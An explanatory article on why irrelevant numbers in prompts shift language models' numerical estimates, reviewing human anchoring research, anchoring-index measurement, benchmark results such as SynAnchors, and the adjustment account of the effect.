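# Why irrelevant numbers in a prompt shift the numerical answers of large language models

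## Anchoring and how a language model produces a number

Anchoring is people's tendency to shift a numerical estimate towards a number they have just seen, even when that number has nothing to do with the question. In the best-known demonstration, from 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop on either 10 or 65. Participants first judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who had seen 10 and 45 among those who had seen 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

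The effect still appears in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions. Its version used anchors of 12 and 65, and participants estimated the number of African countries rather than the percentage. Mean estimates were 26.36 after the low anchor and 48.22 after the high one.

Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues, shift their answers in a similar way, though the size of the shift varies a good deal with the model and the question. The number shown beforehand is the anchor, and the anchoring effect is the shift towards it, compared with an answer given without an anchor or with a different one. Explaining the effect is harder than showing that it exists, because psychologists still disagree about what causes it in people, and a language model's internal structure is quite different from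 a person's.

### Two ways of showing an anchor

In the wheel experiment, the number came from a visibly random source, and participants had to compare it with the true value. Later researchers separated these two features.

Most later studies keep the comparison question. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, wrote 60 questions of this type for language models. One prompt asks how many fjords there are in Norway, adds "Is it higher or lower than 2500?" and tells the model to reply with a single word. A second message repeats the question about fjords without the number and asks for a value. The anchor and the model's own "Higher" or "Lower" are still in the conversation at that point. That reply should, if anything, work against anchoring, because a model that has just answered "Lower" has ruled out everything above 2500, which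 should push its estimate down and away from the anchor.

The other procedure omits the comparison and states the number as part of an unrelated fact. Huang and colleagues wrote 40 questions like this. One opens with "The slot machine stopped on 114" and then asks what a pelican weighs in kilograms. The 114 is an incidental anchor because the prompt doesn't suggest it as a possible weight. The fjord prompt does present 2500 as a figure worth considering, and a reader could reasonably suspect that the question's writer chose it for a reason. An explanation of anchoring that depends on either of these features will have trouble accounting for an effect from the slot machine number.

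Huang and colleagues label the two procedures "semantic priming" and "numerical priming". These labels are a little misleading, because priming is only one of several candidate mechanisms compatible with the procedures.

Tests of incidental anchors also need a careful control. Huang and colleagues compare against a prompt without the slot-machine sentence, so any effect of adding an odd sentence is counted as an effect of the number. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, keep the sentence in both prompts and, in the control, replace only the number with a string of Xs of the same length.

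### The anchoring index

A gap of 20 percentage points on one question cannot be compared directly with a gap of 1,200 miles on another. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) proposed a way to compare such gaps in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that reruns classic experiments with AI agents as participants, describes their design. Of 156 students at Berkeley, 53 estimated 15 uncertain quantities without seeing an anchor. Jacowitz and Kahneman used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors, so that the anchors were about equally extreme on every question. The other 103 students answered a comparison question about each quantity and then estimated it.

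The anchoring index divides the distance that the estimates moved by the distance between the anchors:

anchoring index = (median estimate with high anchor − median estimate with low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

In one question, Huang and colleagues ask how much water the world's commercial avocado growers use in a year, in billions of cubic metres. The true value is 6.9, and the anchors are 3.65 and 10.85. Suppose a model's median estimate is 5.5 with the low anchor and 8.4 with the high one (these medians are invented for illustration). The estimates differ by 2.9 and the anchors by 7.2, so the index is 2.9 / 7.2, or about 0.40, which means the answers moved 40% as far as the anchors did. An index of 0 would mean that the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 would mean that the answers moved as far as the anchors did.

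The same calculation works for published results. A later paper on the *robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* quotes medians for Jacowitz and Kahneman's question about the length of the Mississippi, and *Twin-2K-500* includes a question about the tallest redwood.

| Question | Anchors | Estimates | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| African countries in the UN, % (1974) | 10 and 65 | 25 and 45 | 0.36 |
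| African countries in the UN, number (2025) | 12 and 65 | 26.36 and 48.22 (means) | 0.41 |
| Length of the Mississippi, miles | 70 and 2,000 | 300 and 1,500 | 0.62 |
| Tallest redwood, feet | 85 and 1,000 | 165 and 839.18 (means) | 0.74 |
| Water for avocados (invented medians) | 3.65 and 10.85 | 5.5 and 8.4 | 0.40 |

Huang and colleagues put the usual human range at 0.4 to 0.6, but single questions clearly stray outside it.

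The index measures movement, not error. *Fooling with facts* (Yasseri and Reher, 2019) reports an experiment in a mobile game whose players predict real events. The anchors were true and relevant. Players predicting the duration of a flight, for instance, could unlock either its shortest or its longest time over a recent ten-day period. The mean index was 0.61, almost exactly the figure for the Mississippi. Moving towards a recent flight time is arguably sensible, so an index of 0.6 could mean either that people were misled or that they were well informed.

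Some studies of models also change the formula. Huang and colleagues take the absolute value of the index because some models' answers moved away from the anchor on a few questions. Such shifts then raise the average instead of lowering it, and random variation can no longer cancel out. For incidental anchors, they use the average relative change in the answer, which also ignores direction. If a model lowered its estimate of a pelican's weight after the slot machine stopped on 114, that would count as much as raising it by the same amount.

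### From prompt to number

Almost all current language models are transformers, and a few facts about how transformers work are enough to follow the dispute over anchoring.

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or strings of digits. For each token, the model looks up a vector, which is a list of a few thousand values. The rest of the computation is arithmetic on these vectors, done in a stack of layers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion learned weights, has 28 layers, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32.

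Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. At each token, it scores that token and all earlier ones, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and adds a weighted average of the information it reads from those positions to the current vector. Training determines which tokens a head weights heavily and what it copies from them. The feed-forward block, also called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), then transforms the vector at each position independently. Researchers often credit these blocks with storing much of a model's factual knowledge.

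The 114 from the slot machine is near the start of the prompt, and the model produces its answer at the end. Within a single pass through the network, only attention can move information from one to the other. Every explanation of anchoring in a transformer therefore needs attention heads, so showing that some heads matter does not favour any one explanation. The explanations differ on whether the heads carry the number itself or something that earlier layers have already worked out from it.

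At the final position the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function known as softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If token *i* has logit *zᵢ*, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It follows that the gap between two logits, the logit difference, fixes the odds between the two tokens: p_a / p_b = exp(z_a − z_b). Suppose that on a multiple-choice question the logit of the correct option exceeds that of the anchor's option by 2. The odds are then about 7.4 to 1. If an anchor cuts the lead to 1, the odds fall to about 2.7 to 1. (These numbers are invented too.) A model that always gives its top choice would still answer correctly, and anyone looking only at the answers would conclude that the anchor had done nothing. Owusu and colleagues turned their estimation questions into multiple-choice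 ones with nine lettered options partly for this reason, since each possible answer then has a single logit to measure.

Most systems sample, drawing the next token at random according to the model's probabilities rather than always taking the most probable one, so the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. Huang and colleagues therefore asked a model each comparison question 100 times with each anchor and compared the medians. The spread of the answers depends on the model's certainty, meaning how concentrated its probabilities are on one answer before any anchor appears.

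The system adds each new token to the text and runs the model again, so a long number comes out in pieces, leading digits first. The tokenizer determines where each piece begins and ends. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, describe two common policies. Qwen models and early Llama models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open-weight models have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits. Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left, according to *IGC* (2025), a paper on building a calculator into that model. The anchor 2500 is therefore four tokens for Qwen (2, 5, 0, 0) and two for Llama 3.1 8B (250, 0).

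*Tokenization counts* (2024) found that adding commas to long numbers, which forces the digits to be grouped from the right, raised a commercial model's score on arithmetic problems from 75.6% to 97.8%.

Tokens have no built-in indication of a number's size. Dutulescu and colleagues note that a model must learn the difference between 153 and 154 from the contexts in which each appears, and they link this to errors such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9. Models do learn a good deal about magnitude. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) measured the distances between the internal vectors of six small models for the numbers 4 to 20. These distances tracked the differences between the numbers' logarithms, with peak correlations of 0.60 to 0.93 depending on the model. A model therefore represents a number both as a string of symbols and, more roughly, as a magnitude,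 and an anchor could act through either. Suppose the anchor is 2,500. If an attention head in Llama copied its first token, 250, to the answer position, the answer might be 250 or 250,000. An influence on magnitude would instead favour numbers close to the anchor, such as 2,400.

### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further on requests paired with suitable replies, and usually also on people's preferences between replies. A reasoning model is trained further, largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, to write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer.

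Instruction tuning changes how confident a model is, which complicates comparisons with base models. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compared matched pairs of base and tuned models and found that tuning tended to raise confidence but had no consistent effect on how well confidence matched accuracy. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), larger instruction-tuned models often assigned their answer a probability close to 1. A hundred samples from such a model may all be the same number, in which case an anchor could shift the logits appreciably without changing the median.

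Anchoring is harder to trace inside a reasoning model than through a single pass, because the model's intermediate steps become part of the text that the final answer draws on. An anchor can then affect the answer through a sentence that the model itself wrote, perhaps one that dismisses the anchor as irrelevant. The studies of internals by Owusu and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues used 2024 models with seven or eight billion weights and no long reasoning, which are very different from the systems that most people use at the end of 2026.

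### Four explanations, and why the output cannot choose between them

Psychologists developed three of the main explanations of anchoring to account for it in people, and the structure of transformers suggests a fourth. On the adjustment account, the estimate starts at the anchor and moves towards a plausible value, but not far enough. On the selective accessibility account, considering the anchor as a possible answer brings to mind knowledge that fits it, and the estimate is based on that knowledge. On the evidence account, the person or model treats the number as a hint about the answer and weighs it against what they already believe. On the attention account, attention heads carry the number itself from the prompt to the position where the model produces its answer.

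It is tempting to reason that if a model's answers shift as people's do, the cause must be the same. The avocado example shows why this does not follow. Suppose that without any anchor the model would say 6.75. Adjustment that starts at 3.65 and covers 60% of the distance to 6.75 stops at 5.51. Treating 3.65 as a hint with 40% of the weight, and the prior estimate as having the other 60%, also gives 5.51. With the high anchor both calculations give 8.39. These are the invented medians from before, to within rounding, and the agreement is no accident, because the two procedures are the same equation:

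estimate = 0.6 × 6.75 + 0.4 × anchor

Selective accessibility has no formula of this kind, but a model that recalled mostly facts suggesting low water use could easily answer 5.5 too. Simple copying can also produce the pattern. If a model repeated the anchor in 40% of runs and answered 6.75 in the rest, its mean answers would again be 5.51 and 8.39. The copying would show in the median, which would stay at 6.75, so there is good reason to look at the whole spread of answers and not just one summary figure.

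A model may also have read about the experiment, since many textbooks and articles describe the wheel of fortune, usually with its numbers. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) put the question about African countries to language models. To guard against memorisation, it added questions about other groups of countries and replaced 10 and 65 with pairs the same distance apart, from 15 and 70 up to 35 and 90. These changes address a memorised pair of numbers, but they do less to rule out the possibility that the training text contains many human estimates that were themselves anchored, and that the model has learned to continue text in the same way.

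Cacioli's study offers a parallel from outside anchoring research. People often perceive a smooth range of stimuli, such as speech sounds, as separate categories, and they distinguish two stimuli more easily when a category boundary lies between them. Cacioli found a geometric counterpart of this effect in all six models. The vectors for numbers on either side of 10 were further apart than the numbers' logarithms predicted, and the effect was stronger at 100. It was absent at 15, where the number of digits doesn't change. The Llama, Mistral and Phi models showed the effect but could not reliably identify which side of the boundary a number was on. Cacioli concludes that the format of the input is enough to produce the pattern, without any knowledge of the categories.

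The Llama models don't fit that conclusion well. Their tokenizer gives 9 and 10 one token each, and token indices alone don't show that 10 is longer, so the jump between the two numbers in these models presumably comes from how people use them in writing. Still, under either explanation, the models showed a well-known human pattern but could not report the distinction it would ordinarily imply.

Huang and colleagues also say that their measures compare models with people without presuming an identical process. The term "human-like" would not identify a single process anyway, because psychologists disagree about how anchoring works in humans. Researchers can distinguish the four accounts by testing a case where they predict different answers, such as a prompt containing a number openly labeled as random. They can also intervene inside the network, for instance by replacing an internal state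 with the corresponding state from a run that had no anchor.

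## How much irrelevant numbers move model answers

Huang and colleagues published their 60 comparison questions and 40 incidental-anchor questions as a benchmark, SynAnchors, and tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on them. The models ranged from Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest, with half a billion weights, to GPT-4o and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. DeepSeek-R1 also drafted the questions from a few human examples, and human annotators kept those with a checkable answer that common models were unlikely to know. Because the set was designed to elicit anchoring effectively, the results probably overstate how often the effect occurs on questions in general.

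### The SynAnchors results

Huang and colleagues counted a comparison question as anchored if a model's 100 answers after the high anchor differed significantly from its 100 after the low one (t-test, p < 0.05) and the anchoring index was above 0.4. For Qwen3-235B, they collected 30 answers instead of 100 because of budget limits. For each incidental anchor, they compared 100 answers with the extra sentence to 100 without it, and counted the question as anchored if a paired t-test was significant and the average relative change was above 0.2. They trimmed the top and bottom 15% of answers, capped every index and relative change at 1, and excluded any question with fewer than 30 usable answers per group.

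Huang and colleagues report percentages. The counts below are the whole numbers that reproduce those percentages, to within rounding.

| Model | Mean index, comparison questions | Anchored, comparison questions | Anchored, incidental anchors | Anchored, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.500 | 1 of 2 | 22 of 36 | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.618 | 21 of 44 | 27 of 40 | 57.1% |
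| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.590 | 17 of 29 | 14 of 38 | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.463 | 26 of 60 | 14 of 40 | 40.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.606 | 34 of 54 | 13 of 38 | 51.1% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.389 | 10 of 26 | 18 of 40 | 42.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.394 | 23 of 60 | 11 of 38 | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.475 | 29 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 22 of 60 | 5 of 39 | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.321 | 20 of 60 | 2 of 40 | 22.0% |
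| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.278 | 19 of 60 | 6 of 40 | 25.0% |

The share of anchored questions ranges from 22% to 61% across the models. Within a family, the larger model always has the lower share. Llama's share falls from 57% at one billion weights to 35% at eight billion, and GPT-4o's is ten percentage points below GPT-4o-mini's. Size is not the only influence, though, because the four models with seven or eight billion weights range from 35% to 51%.

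Qwen2.5-0.5B gave enough usable answers to only two of the 60 comparison questions, so its index of 0.500 is an average over those two, and its overall 61% comes almost entirely from incidental anchors.

Huang and colleagues conclude that incidental anchors have less effect, and the rates are lower for eight of the eleven models. The exceptions are Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Falcon3-7B. They failed to follow the format on 58, 16 and 34 comparison questions respectively, so their comparison rates cover only the remaining questions and are weak evidence against the conclusion. Incidental anchors had the lower rate in all seven models with at least 54 usable comparison questions.

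Incidental anchors have hardly any effect on the strongest models. Qwen3-235B was anchored on 2 of 40 questions, which is about how many a test with a threshold of p < 0.05 would flag even if the anchor did nothing. GPT-4o (5 of 39) and DeepSeek-R1 (6 of 40) were only a little above that level.

The effect also varies across questions. DeepSeek-R1's mean index of 0.278 is well below the 0.4 threshold, yet about a third of its comparison questions exceeded it. An explanation that predicts the same proportional pull on every question would not fit these results.

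### When a measure ignores direction

Because the SynAnchors measures ignore direction, random variation can look like anchoring, especially with incidental anchors. Suppose a model is asked for a pelican's weight and answers 5 kg in half of its runs and 8 kg in the other half, and the sentence about the slot machine has no effect. Pairing the answers at random gives four equally common cases.

| Answer without the anchor | Answer with the anchor | Change | Unsigned relative change |
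|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kg | 5 kg | 0 | 0% |
| 5 kg | 8 kg | +3 kg | 60% |
| 8 kg | 5 kg | −3 kg | 37.5% |
| 8 kg | 8 kg | 0 | 0% |

The average change in kilograms is zero, as expected. The average unsigned change is 24%, above the SynAnchors threshold of 20%.

The t-test offers some protection, because it uses the signed differences and would usually find nothing here. But once random variation has cleared the 20% threshold, any significant shift is enough for the question to count, even a shift in the wrong direction. Suppose the odd opening sentence makes the model answer 8 kg in only 30% of runs. Its mean answer falls from 6.5 to 5.9 kg, away from the anchor of 114. With 100 pairs, a drop of that size typically gives a p-value of about 0.004, and the average unsigned change is 22%. The pelican question would count as anchored. (These calculations leave out the trimming.)

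Random variation could also exaggerate the differences between models. The average unsigned change for incidental anchors falls from 0.62 for Llama-3.2-1B to 0.08 for Qwen3-235B. Small models' answers probably vary more at random, which would produce part of that decline even if the anchors had no effect on any model.

This problem affects comparison questions less, because the median of 100 answers is fairly stable. For these questions, taking the absolute value matters mainly when a model moves away from the anchor. This is one reason to be careful with Huang and colleagues' conclusion that most models anchor at least as strongly as people. Six of the eleven mean indices are at or above 0.4, the lower end of the human range, but they are averages of unsigned, capped values.

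A signed measure with a matched control avoids most of these difficulties. For example, two prompts can be identical except that the slot machine stops on 2 in one and on 114 in the other. Any effect of the odd sentence about the machine is then present in both prompts and cancels when one answer is subtracted from the other. Because the difference keeps its sign, random variation averages towards zero over many questions, and a shift away from the anchor counts against the anchoring effect.

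The choice of control matters for comparison questions too. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses a control prompt that only asks for an estimate, while its other prompt first asks the model to compare the quantity with a given number. A difference between the answers could come from the number or from the act of comparing. The models also answered on an 11-point percentage scale, which could hide a small shift.

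Comparing a model's answers under a high anchor and a low anchor doesn't show which anchor moved the answer. That requires a third prompt without an anchor. *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that high anchors affect models more than low ones. Some asymmetry of this kind can come from measuring shifts in absolute rather than proportional terms. If the unanchored estimate is 100 and anchors of 150 and 67 each pull it halfway in proportional terms, the results are about 122 and 82, a rise of 22 and a fall of 18.

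### How much the set-up matters

Even signed indices vary widely with the details of the experiment. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, combined nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families with three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. That makes 2,430 versions of the experiment, each with its own anchoring index. The indices ranged from clearly negative, through zero, to more than 1. A researcher who reported only some of these versions could conclude that models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor, or that they move away from anchors.

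This doesn't mean the effect is arbitrary. Each version used a single question, and human indices for single questions also vary widely (from 0.36 to 0.74 in the table of human results above). Averaging over many questions would narrow the range. Vaccaro describes the exercise as an illustration and takes no position on whether the effect in models is real. Still, the exercise shows that little can be learned from testing one model with one prompt and a few questions.

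In a pricing experiment, *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* tested five models with 20 runs under each of two anchors and found an index of about 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4.5. The other three models each gave the same answer in every run under both anchors, so their index is 0, but the anchors may still have changed the probabilities behind those answers. On the SynAnchors comparison questions, GPT-4o's mean index was higher, at 0.34.

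### The same number as random output or reliable information

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) applied a signed measure to newer models. Jhang published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main data, as Vaccaro recommends. The anchoring experiment used 36 factual questions from SynAnchors and 24 new ones, with 10 of the 60 set aside for development and screening and the other 50 used in the main test.

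For every question, Jhang set the high anchor at 1.5 times the true value and the low anchor at the true value divided by 1.5. If the true value is 90, the anchors are 135 and 60. In one pair of prompts, Jhang described these numbers as output from an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the true value was higher or lower. Another pair used the same numbers but attributed them to a reliable reference source. A fifth prompt had no anchor. The random numbers are not incidental anchors in the sense used here, because Jhang still asked the model to compare them with the true value.

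The design separates the number in the prompt from how much reason there is to trust it, which most experiments mix together. The number is held constant, so the two descriptions should produce the same shift if only its presence matters. A model that weighs the number by its reliability should move more when the source is reliable. According to Jhang, AnchorBench, a benchmark that Borjigin and colleagues published in 2026, also separates plausible from irrelevant anchors, across several routes by which an anchor can enter a prompt.

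Jhang calculated the anchoring index from logarithms:

log index = (ln estimate after high anchor − ln estimate after low anchor) ÷ (ln high anchor − ln low anchor)

Logarithms treat proportional changes symmetrically. In the pelican example, going from 5 to 8 kg is a rise of 60% and going back is a fall of 37.5%, so the percentage changes don't add up to zero, but the changes in the logarithm do. In Jhang's experiment, the high anchor is always 2.25 times the low one. An index of 1 means the answers also differ by a factor of 2.25, and an index of 0.5 means they differ by a factor of 1.5.

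The models were GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning settings, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and Qwen3-8B with reasoning off. Their responses to the numbers from the random generator varied widely. Qwen3-8B had a mean index of 0.946, so its answers moved almost as far as the anchors did. The index for gpt-oss-120b was 0.039, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small mean indices. Neither Sonnet nor gpt-oss-120b showed a statistically reliable effect of the random numbers, although Jhang points out that a non-significant result does not prove there is no effect. The models also differed in how they responded to the description of the source.

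Qwen3-8B's result is striking because the prompt includes a statement that the number is unrelated to the question. But the result comes from one small model and is only descriptive, because Jhang included Qwen3-8B as a benchmark and planned no formal tests for it.

### One estimate or five

Jhang also asked every question in a second format. The model gave five estimates and assigned each a weight for how likely it was, and Jhang took the weighted average as the answer. Anchors had less influence in this format for Qwen3-8B, but more for gpt-oss-120b.

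| Model | Index, one estimate | Ratio of high-anchor to low-anchor answers | Index, five estimates | Ratio of high-anchor to low-anchor answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 2.15 | 0.338 | 1.32 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.039 | 1.03 | 0.197 | 1.17 |

The ratios follow from the indices and the fixed factor of 2.25 between the anchors.

Both changes might occur because a model that has to produce five candidates may include the anchor, or a number close to it, among them. Averaging the candidates would then weaken the anchor's effect on a model that would otherwise have repeated it, and strengthen the effect on a model that would otherwise have ignored it. Suppose the model puts a weight of 0.2 on the anchor and the rest on the true value. The weighted averages are then 1.10 and 0.93 times the true value, which gives an index of 0.20, almost exactly the figure for gpt-oss-120b. This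 is only a conjecture, since many other sets of candidates would produce the same index, but the individual estimates would make it easy to check.

The range of the answer scale may also matter. In a pilot with four problems per condition, Jhang gave GPT-4o-mini irrelevant high and low anchors and asked for several estimates. The results for the two anchors differed by 3.27 percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100, and by 0.87 points on a scale from 0 to 13.

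That difference is not clear evidence of copying, even though a number such as 60 cannot be repeated on a scale that ends at 13. In a larger experiment by Jhang, four models solved probability problems containing several relevant percentages. On the scale from 0 to 100, 40 of 128 responses included a number that exactly matched one of those percentages, compared with only one response on the scale from 0 to 13. Yet the models' errors grew by nearly 7 percentage points on the smaller scale, and when Jhang converted the answers back to percentages and looked for approximate matches, there was no reliable change.

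### Whether reasoning reduces the effect

On SynAnchors, the two reasoning models had the lowest rates. Jhang cites a similar result by Takenami and colleagues (2025), who found less anchoring in reasoning models during simulated price negotiations. However, the SynAnchors comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the reasoning models were also very large and newer than most of the others. GPT-4o, which does not produce long reasoning, had a rate only two points higher than DeepSeek-R1's.

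*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared models with different amounts of reasoning on six cognitive biases and found, by contrast, that the reasoning version within a model family was never the less biased one. More reasoning did not reduce anchoring. The test had only five anchoring questions, so it cannot overturn the SynAnchors result, but it casts doubt on whether reasoning alone explains the lower rates.

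### Known facts and invented quantities

A more basic reason newer models may appear immune is that they can already answer the questions correctly. In Jhang's screening round, which checked for this, GPT-6.1 Sol and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash answered so many correctly that Jhang withdrew their planned anchoring tests. Most of the questions came from SynAnchors, whose annotators had chosen them partly because models were unlikely to answer them correctly, which is evidently no longer true of some current models.

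If a model knows that a value is 90, it can answer 90 even if the prompt mentions 60 or 135. This is consistent with every account of anchoring, so an index of 0 on such a question doesn't favour any of them. It is also weak evidence of how the model would respond to a question it couldn't answer. Ignoring a number from a reliable source isn't a mistake if the model knows the number is wrong.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b had a median anchoring index of 0.000 on general-knowledge questions. On questions about invented quantities, which the model could not have learned about, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01. Each condition included 150 to 160 items, and the pattern held whichever persona the prompt gave the model. Jhang's value of 0.039 for the same model on factual questions is consistent with the general-knowledge result.

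In 3 to 4% of cases with invented quantities, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher, even though it had no information about the particular quantity.

An index near 1 on an invented quantity need not indicate bias, because the anchor is the only figure available and using it may be the most sensible response. The informative cases are those where a model knows something about the quantity but not its exact value. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* proposes questions that vary in how much the model knows about the answer, but this test has not yet been run. *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* finds that anchors shift a model's answers less when the model is more certain, whether or not it is right.

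### Regularities to explain

The four accounts have to fit these findings, some of them firmer than others:

- Anchors have little or no effect on facts a model knows, and can determine the answer almost completely when it knows nothing.
- Comparison questions usually produce larger effects than incidental anchors, whose effect in the strongest SynAnchors models is close to the level expected by chance.
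- Larger models in the same family anchor less on SynAnchors, while the evidence on reasoning is mixed.
- Describing a number as random does not stop at least one small model from following it.
- Asking for five weighted estimates weakened the effect in Qwen3-8B and strengthened it in gpt-oss-120b.
- High anchors pull more than low ones, though the choice of scale may account for part of the difference.

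## The adjustment account

Tversky and Kahneman explained their wheel-of-fortune result with a two-stage process they called anchoring and adjustment. People take the number they are shown as a preliminary answer, then adjust it using what else they know. They usually adjust too little, so the final answer stays too close to the starting number. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder et al., 2017) describes another of Tversky and Kahneman's examples, in which people produce the starting number themselves. When estimating 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to 8, they sometimes start from the product of the first four numbers, 24, which is far below the full product of 40,320.

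The usual explanation for why people stop adjusting too soon is that they stop at the first value that seems plausible. According to *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*, a person first decides whether the true value is above or below the anchor, then moves to a new value and checks whether it is reasonable. If it is, they report it. Otherwise, they move further away and check again. Someone who is unsure finds many values reasonable and, because they start from the anchor, reaches the closest of those values first.

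Suppose a person answering the avocado question would accept anything from 5.5 to 8.4 billion cubic metres (the range is invented). They stop at 5.5 when they start from the low anchor of 3.65, and at 8.4 when they start from the high anchor of 10.85. Their anchoring index is 0.40. A better-informed person who accepts only 6.5 to 7 has an index of 0.07. The account therefore predicts that anchoring weakens as certainty increases, which researchers have found in both people and models.

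The account also predicts an index close to 1 for anchors inside the plausible range, because there is no reason to move away from such a number. That fits gpt-oss-120b, which had an index of 0.90 to 1.01 on invented quantities, where almost any value is plausible, though simple copying would give the same result. Far outside the range, the anchor's exact value should stop mattering, because a person starting from 50 would also stop at 8.4. People come close to this. According to Lieder and colleagues, Chapman and Johnson found in 1994 that raising an already unrealistic anchor has less effect than raising a realistic one by the same amount.

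The account explains incidental anchors less well, since it's hard to see why anyone would start from a slot machine's number when estimating a pelican's weight. Lieder and colleagues suggest that people reuse a number as a starting point because they have compared the quantity with it. Incidental anchors do have smaller and less dependable effects in people, and the strongest models on SynAnchors barely responded to them.

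### Anchors people generate and anchors they are given

If adjustment takes effort, then paying people for accuracy should move their answers further from the anchor, and distracting or rushing them should keep their answers closer to it. For a long time, the evidence contradicted these predictions. Payment made no difference in the wheel experiment, and later studies with supplied anchors mostly found that payment, warnings and time pressure made little difference. Many psychologists concluded that some other process, such as selective accessibility, caused anchoring.

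In work that began in 2001, Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich argued that people do adjust from anchors they generate themselves. Americans asked for the boiling point of water on Mount Everest often recall 212°F, the figure at sea level, and work downwards because they know from the outset that the answer is lower. In experiments that Epley and Gilovich published in 2006, time pressure, mental load and alcohol all reduced adjustment from anchors of this kind, and payment for accuracy increased it, as predicted if adjustment takes effort. They concluded that supplied anchors must work in some other way.

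If they were right, adjustment would have little to do with irrelevant numbers in prompts, because those are supplied anchors.

Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson replied in 2010 that the difference depends on whether people know which way to adjust. In their experiments, payment increased adjustment from both kinds of anchor, but only when people knew the direction. Zhang explains in *Psychological Mechanism of Anchoring Effect from the Perspective of Attitude Change Theory* that people without that knowledge may decide they have gone too far and move back towards the anchor. Extra effort then pushes some estimates away from the anchor and others towards it, so the average hardly changes. This would explain why payment failed in the wheel experiment even if people were adjusting.

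Other findings on effort are less favourable to the adjustment account. If adjustment depends on working memory and limited mental effort, people with higher scores on cognitive tests should anchor less, and people who are groggy from being woken at night should anchor more. *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect* found no direct relationship between test scores and anchoring, in line with several earlier studies, and *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* reports that grogginess does not increase anchoring. Neither result rules out adjustment.

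### Stopping early as an efficient choice

Lieder and colleagues accept that people adjust too little and ask whether this is really a mistake. Their model is "resource-rational", meaning that it makes the best use of limited time and computation. It works as follows:

1. Take the anchor as the current estimate.
2. Consider a small change to it, up or down.
3. Compare how probable the new value and the current one are, given what the person knows. The more probable the new value is relative to the current one, the more likely the person is to make the change.
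4. Repeat for a set number of steps and report the value reached.

*Pause before action* identifies the procedure as the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which statisticians use to draw samples from complicated probability distributions. In its simplest form the rule in step 3 is

probability of making the change = min(1, p(new value) ÷ p(current value))

If 4.3 is twice as probable as 4.0, the procedure always accepts a move from 4.0 to 4.3 and accepts the reverse move half the time. The estimate drifts towards plausible values, although some steps go in the wrong direction, so nobody has to know the right direction in advance.

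After enough steps, the estimate is correct on average and the anchor no longer affects it. But each step takes time. In the model, the number of steps is the one that minimises the combined penalty for time and expected error, and it is usually small. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) had already shown in an earlier version that the procedure can give reasonably accurate answers long before its starting point stops influencing them.

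A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose the anchor is 3.65, the person's knowledge points to 6.75, and each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance on average. An error costs 1 point per billion cubic metres and a step costs 0.3 points. (All the costs are invented.)

| Steps | Average estimate | Cost of error | Cost of time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.65 | 3.10 | 0 | 3.10 |
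| 2 | 4.77 | 1.98 | 0.6 | 2.58 |
| 4 | 5.48 | 1.27 | 1.2 | 2.47 |
| 6 | 5.94 | 0.81 | 1.8 | 2.61 |
| 8 | 6.23 | 0.52 | 2.4 | 2.92 |

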